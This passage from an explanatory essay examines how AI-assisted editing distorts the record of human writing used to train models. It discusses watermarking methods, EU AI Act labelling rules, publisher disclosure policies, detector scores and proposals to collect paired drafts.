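To choose between them, a model would need information about how AI editing affects a text's neutrality. The best evidence would be drafts paired with their published versions, but the drafts are rarely public. Older texts help only if opinions haven't changed since 2022. Some losses can't be corrected at all, because a model that identified Colin's post as AI-edited still couldn't infer that he had originally mentioned his hat.

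Pretraining doesn't reward a model for correcting for AI assistance, since the model has to predict the page as published. It might learn to distinguish unaided from assisted writing and still draw on both when someone asks what plumbers think. Asking specifically for writing "without AI" might give a better answer.

Researchers who compared models trained on drafts with models trained on published versions could also test whether larger models learn to allow for AI help. They would train models of several sizes on a mixture of drafts and published versions, with dates but no labels showing which texts had AI help. If the larger models predicted unaided writing almost as well as models trained only on drafts, that would be good evidence that they can allow for it. If the gap stayed the same as model size increased, developers would need labels.

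### Would these people have published without AI?

AI assistance may help people publish more when they would otherwise publish little. Dolezal and colleagues mention non-native speakers and people with different levels of literacy. A slightly distorted account of their views could be more useful to a future model than no account.

Suppose 100 people share an uncommon view but find writing in English difficult. Without AI, 20 of them publish something about it. With AI, 50 do, but editing blurs the view beyond recognition in 30% of their texts. That leaves 35 texts that express it, which is 15 more than before. In general, the number grows if:

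growth in publishing × share of texts that keep the view > 1

Here the number of texts expressing the uncommon view grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75. But if everyone else also publishes 2.5 times as much and loses nothing in editing, the view's share of the corpus falls by about 30%. Whether a model then learns the view better depends on whether learning it requires more examples or an accurate estimate of how common it is.

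The available evidence shows who uses AI, but not who would have written nothing without it. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate much higher AI use in biomedical papers from outside the mainly English-speaking countries, but many of those scientists would have published anyway, with more effort or a paid editor. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed readers' impressions of people most when their own writing was weakest. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than three. AI may therefore give readers the most misleading impression of the people who benefit most from its help.

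An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would interview people who rarely post online to learn their views on a local issue, then randomly offer a third of them a chatbot to help them write a post about it, a third a human editor, and a third no help. The number of people who posted in each group would show how each kind of help affected participation, and comparing the posts with the interviews would show how much of each person's view the posts preserved.

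## What can developers, publishers and lawmakers do to preserve a record of human writing?

Copies of the web from before late 2022 contain almost no text written with chatbots, but nobody has an equally reliable source of newer human writing. EU law now requires AI companies to mark much of the text their models produce. It exempts proofreading and translation, though, and a mark can't show how much of a text a person wrote. Drafts paired with their published versions could show that, but so far only small research collections of such pairs exist.

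| Option | What it can establish | Main cost | How it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated archives | That a text existed before chatbots | The text goes out of date | Wrong dates, old machine translation | In use |
| Watermarks | That a particular company's model processed the text | Companies must add marks and provide detectors | Short texts, heavy rewriting | In use at some companies |
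| Disclosure | What help the author admits to | Readers may lose interest | Few authors disclose | In use, but rare |
| Editing scores | Roughly how much AI changed the wording | Running a detector on every page | Light edits, help with ideas | Detectors exist; training on the scores is a proposal |
| Writing-process records | Which words the author typed or pasted | Privacy | People can retype AI text | Tools exist, but crawlers don't collect the records |
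| Paired drafts | What changed between draft and publication | Collecting drafts with consent | Volunteers may not be typical | Small research collections |

### Old copies of the web

The most reliable evidence of a page's age is the date someone else copied it. Website owners can easily change the date on a page, so a post marked 2019 may contain sentences that a chatbot rewrote last week. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 can't contain those sentences.

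A few wrong dates would do little harm to a collection of pages dated before ChatGPT's release. If 2% of the pages were actually written later, and 35% of those contained AI text (the share Pew Research Center found among pages dated after the release), only 0.7% of the collection would contain AI text.

Machines produced some old text too, however. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) searched the code of web pages that Google had collected to train its translation system, looking for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Such plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the Tagalog material paired with English, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. These are shares of translated material, not of everything in those languages, but a developer can't assume that a person wrote a Tagalog page from 2015.

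Archives also become outdated. A model that learned about people only from text written before 2022 would have no information about later events, slang or changes of opinion. Old text is more useful as a fixed part of a growing corpus, because keeping the original data slowed or prevented decline in most model collapse experiments.

Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that firms that collected data early may have a lasting advantage. They compare text from before 2022 to steel that was made before the first nuclear explosions and is still needed for sensitive radiation sensors. Newcomers can download Common Crawl's old snapshots for free, so the advantage lies mainly in private data. Companies that run email, messaging or grammar-checking services hold a lot of human writing that no crawler could reach.

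Competition law does little to help newcomers obtain data. Under the EU's rules on abuse of dominance, a company would have to show that the data holder dominates the market, that its refusal to share shuts out competitors, and that it has no good justification for refusing. Such cases take years, and the holder can cite privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Germany introduced a rule for data access in 2021, but Burden and colleagues write that it has yet to prove effective.

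One proposal is to create a right of access to old data, which would be held by a trusted body such as an international organisation. Developers would pay a fee based on the commercial importance of their model, with cheap or free access for research, and some of the money would go to the main contributors. For sensitive data, a developer could send a model to train where the data is stored, without ever receiving a copy.

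The proposal is strongest for material that its writers meant to publish, such as deleted forums and old news archives. It is weaker for email, because people wrote to friends and colleagues, and paying their email provider wouldn't amount to getting their consent. It also doesn't help with text written after 2022.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but the right software can detect. Venugopal and colleagues designed one so that the makers of a translation system could recognise their system's output on the web and keep it out of their training data.

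Their system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence. A secret function turned each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s, and the system favoured candidates with many 1s, provided the translation was nearly as good as the best one. Ordinary text gives about as many 1s as 0s, so if 550 of a page's 1,000 digits are 1s, the probability of getting that many by chance is about 0.1%.

To help the mark survive editing, they calculated the digits from every run of three, four or five words instead of from whole sentences. A 20-word sentence contains 51 such runs, and changing one word in the middle affects 12 of them, leaving the signal in the other 39. Rewriting the whole sentence removes the signal.

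Newer watermarks affect the choice of each token. In the Gumbel-max method, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. The model picks a token by combining these numbers with its own probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely, it picks the one with the higher number, so the chosen numbers average about 0.67, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. If one token has a probability of 1, it is picked whatever its number, so it carries no signal.

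When a model corrects a person's spelling, it mostly copies the draft. Its choice of each word is therefore nearly certain, so the corrected text should have only a weak watermark.

### Estimating the marked share of a mixed text

Most detectors test whether a text has a watermark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, estimate how much of a text still carries one. The Gumbel-max method assigns pseudorandom numbers to tokens, and low numbers are rarer in watermarked text. Counts of low numbers can therefore replace counts of flags in the formula that corrects for detector errors.

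Suppose "low" means below 0.1 and the model always chose between two equally likely tokens. Then 10% of the numbers in unmarked text are low, compared with 1% in fully marked text. If 5.5% are low in a mixed text, the marked share is (10 − 5.5) ÷ (10 − 1) = 50%. Li and colleagues improve on this method by using all the numbers instead of only the low ones.

They tested the method on output from three open models, switching the watermark on and off at random from token to token. When the models were set to choose words more freely, the average error for Gumbel-max was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points. When the output was more predictable, the error rose to between 2.6 and 7.5 points, because the models had fewer real choices that could carry the watermark.

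Such accuracy requires a lot of text. In the example with two equally likely tokens, even the best estimate would typically be wrong by about 7 points for a page of 500 tokens, and by about 18 points for a post as short as Colin's. The method is therefore better for estimating the marked share of a whole website or collection than for judging a single page.

Editing removes a larger share of the signal than the share of tokens changed, because each token's number depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on the previous four, changing one token can break the signal in five places, and changing a random 10% of tokens leaves only about 59% of the signal (0.9⁵). Li and colleagues' best estimates of the surviving share were within about a percentage point after random substitutions and insertions, but 4 to 7 points off after deletions. People don't edit at random, so these errors may be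 larger in practice.

The marked share of a text is impossible to recover with another common type of watermark, the green-red watermark. It secretly divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens and makes the model favour green ones. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 60% green tokens. The model may have written a fifth of the text and chosen green every time, or written half the text and chosen green 70% of the time. A detector measures only the overall 60%, so it can't tell these cases apart.

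Even a perfect estimate wouldn't measure how much the model contributed. When a chatbot returns an edited draft, it generates every token again, including the ones it copies from the author. If Colin had received his paragraph back with one comma added, the whole paragraph would have been model output. Identifying what the model changed requires comparing its output with the original draft, because a watermark can only show that the text passed through a model.

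### Which help does EU law cover?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The marking requirement has exceptions, so Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, overstated it by telling French readers on 1 December that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produced.

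AI companies don't have to mark text if their system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples, which correspond closely to the four grades of help:

| Kind of help | Does the AI company have to mark the text? |
|---|---|
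| Correcting spelling and grammar | No |
| Minor polishing that keeps the style and meaning | No |
| Translation | No |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Writing a summary or a first draft | Yes |
| Suggesting ideas for a text the person writes alone | The reply may need a mark, but its wording never reaches the page |

The exception for translation was a late change. An earlier version of the guidelines would have required marks on AI translations, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. Since a model may have generated every word of a translation, the exception leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to know whose wording a corpus contains. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

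Whether an edit counts as polishing or rewriting depends on the case. The edit to Colin's page probably went beyond standard editing, since it weakened his claim about sludge and removed his mistake with the bleed key. A grammar correction that reverses an argument, as Claude Haiku's did, shouldn't qualify for the exception either, but the company's software would have to detect the reversal.

Organisations and professionals have a separate duty to visibly label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance and include fact-checking, so a spelling check isn't enough. If AI substantially rewrites an article after an editor approves it, the exception no longer applies.

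This exception makes sense for readers, who can hold a named editor responsible, but it removes the label from much of the writing that developers value most as training data. For example, the European Commission says that a newspaper article altered by AI and an academic blog that has passed internal peer review need no label. Colin doesn't have to label anything either, because the duty excludes personal, non-professional activity.

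The rules also leave out nearly the first four years of chatbot writing. Companies don't have to mark output from before 2 August 2026, and publishers don't have to label text published before then, so this writing will stay unmarked unless its authors label it themselves.

### What companies mark in practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), its drafters set a minimum length of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, for watermarking text, because marking shorter texts could harm their quality. Colin's 63 words fall well below that, so his page would probably have no watermark even if the chatbot's edit counted as rewriting.

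Anthropic has signed the code and watermarks text from Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company does this for users everywhere. Anthropic expects the watermarks to survive copying and light editing. Google marks text from its Gemini app. When Search Engine Journal compared the companies, OpenAI's provenance page listed marks for images and audio but not for text.

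A mark may appear even where the law doesn't require one. Text that Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated can carry Claude's watermark, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A developer who deleted every marked page would delete some pages written almost entirely by people. A missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, CyberInsider notes, because AI text may lack one if it is short, heavily edited or from an older model. People can also run open models on their own computers without any watermark.

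Companies could make watermarks more useful by using one secret key for text a model writes from an instruction and another for its edits to a user's draft. A crawler with access to both detectors could then keep edited pages and drop generated ones. The detectors still wouldn't show how much the model had changed, and a user could paste in an AI-generated draft to get the watermark for edits.

According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the code also includes an optional alternative in which companies log their output or store fingerprints of it in a registry. A developer could check a page against the registry even if the text had no watermark. However, a record of everything people write with a chatbot would be a serious privacy risk, and simple fingerprints might no longer match after the author changed a few words.

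### What do publishers require?

Publishers tend to exempt the same kinds of help as the EU does. Springer Nature doesn't require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to readability, style and grammar in text that people wrote, so a paper with no declaration may still contain a model's wording. English Wikipedia has prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles since March 2026, but editors may accept a model's basic copyedits to their own writing if they check them and the model adds no content.

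Disclosure of AI use is rare, even where it would be appropriate. In their audit of American newspapers, Jenna Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles flagged for AI use and found disclosures in five. At that rate, labels would hardly help developers filter out AI-assisted text. If 30% of a corpus is AI-assisted and 5% of those texts are labelled, removing the labelled texts lowers the AI-assisted share only to about 29%.

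Authors have little reason to be more open about using AI. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. A label that only said "AI was used" would not distinguish a corrected comma from a complete rewrite, so careful authors would have even less reason to add it.

A more useful disclosure would state how much AI helped with the writing and be included in the page's code, where a crawler could read it automatically and readers wouldn't have to see it. Journals could try this readily, since they already collect declarations of AI use and control the format of their pages. But developers would have to keep the disclosure when they extract the main text, and authors would still have to report their AI use honestly.

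### Labelling pages instead of deleting them

Without waiting for authors or publishers, developers could run a detector such as EditLens on every page and start each page with its estimate of how much AI edited the text. The model would learn how low-scoring text differs from high-scoring text, much as it can learn to associate a web address with a style. To simulate unaided human writing, a user or developer would ask the model for text with a low score.

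The filter in the earlier example deleted 308,000 of a million documents, while labelling would keep them all. The documents labelled "human" would be no purer than the filtered corpus, but the model could still learn about radiators from Colin's page.

This proposal's main weakness is that the model would learn the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flagged formal prose that people wrote without AI, the model would learn that human writing is more casual than it is. Developers could reduce this problem by storing the score separately and recalculating it when detectors improve, which they can't do for pages they have deleted.

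### Records of how a text was written

A record of the writing process can show whether an author typed a paragraph or pasted it in. Word processors already keep version histories, and Grammarly's Authorship tool records which parts of a document someone typed, pasted or generated with AI. These records can support a student or journalist whose work an AI detector has wrongly flagged.

Records of the writing process are weaker evidence when the writer wants to deceive, because a person can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into the document. They also miss ideas the writer took from an earlier chatbot conversation. And a full record can expose what the writer decided not to publish, such as an insult deleted before sending or the name of a confidential source.

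For training data, a short signed summary might be enough. It could record that the author typed 95% of the words and accepted 12 AI suggestions, without including the deleted text. Crawlers would have to preserve the summary, and a trusted company would have to vouch for it. A large corpus of such pages is unlikely soon, but even a small one would give researchers recent writing with good evidence of how people produced it, which they now lack.

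### Collecting drafts with permission

Researchers could answer more questions with paired drafts, from before and after AI editing, than with any other record, because the pairs show exactly what the editing adds and removes. They already have some pairs, such as those of Röttger and colleagues and of Thai and colleagues, and WildChat probably contains many drafts that users pasted into a chatbot. None of these collections shows what people later published for their own reasons.

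A chatbot company could fill this gap by asking users, after they finish editing a text, to donate their draft, the conversation and a link to the published page. The company would remove personal details and give researchers controlled access to the collection. Companies that run grammar checkers could do the same, and some may have suitable records from before ChatGPT.

The collection could be small compared with a pretraining corpus. Suppose AI editing removes 20% of the admissions of error in people's drafts. About 1,500 randomly chosen drafts containing such an admission would be enough to estimate this share to within two percentage points. A developer could use such estimates to judge how far a corpus misrepresents its authors, even without knowing which pages AI had edited.

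However, volunteers might differ from other users. People who are embarrassed by their spelling may be less willing to share a draft, although AI probably changes their writing most. Paying participants and recruiting them at random would help reduce this bias. Researchers could also compare the published pages of people who shared their drafts with those of people who refused but allowed a link to their page. Researchers would have to collect new pairs of drafts and published pages regularly, since a new model may edit differently from the last.
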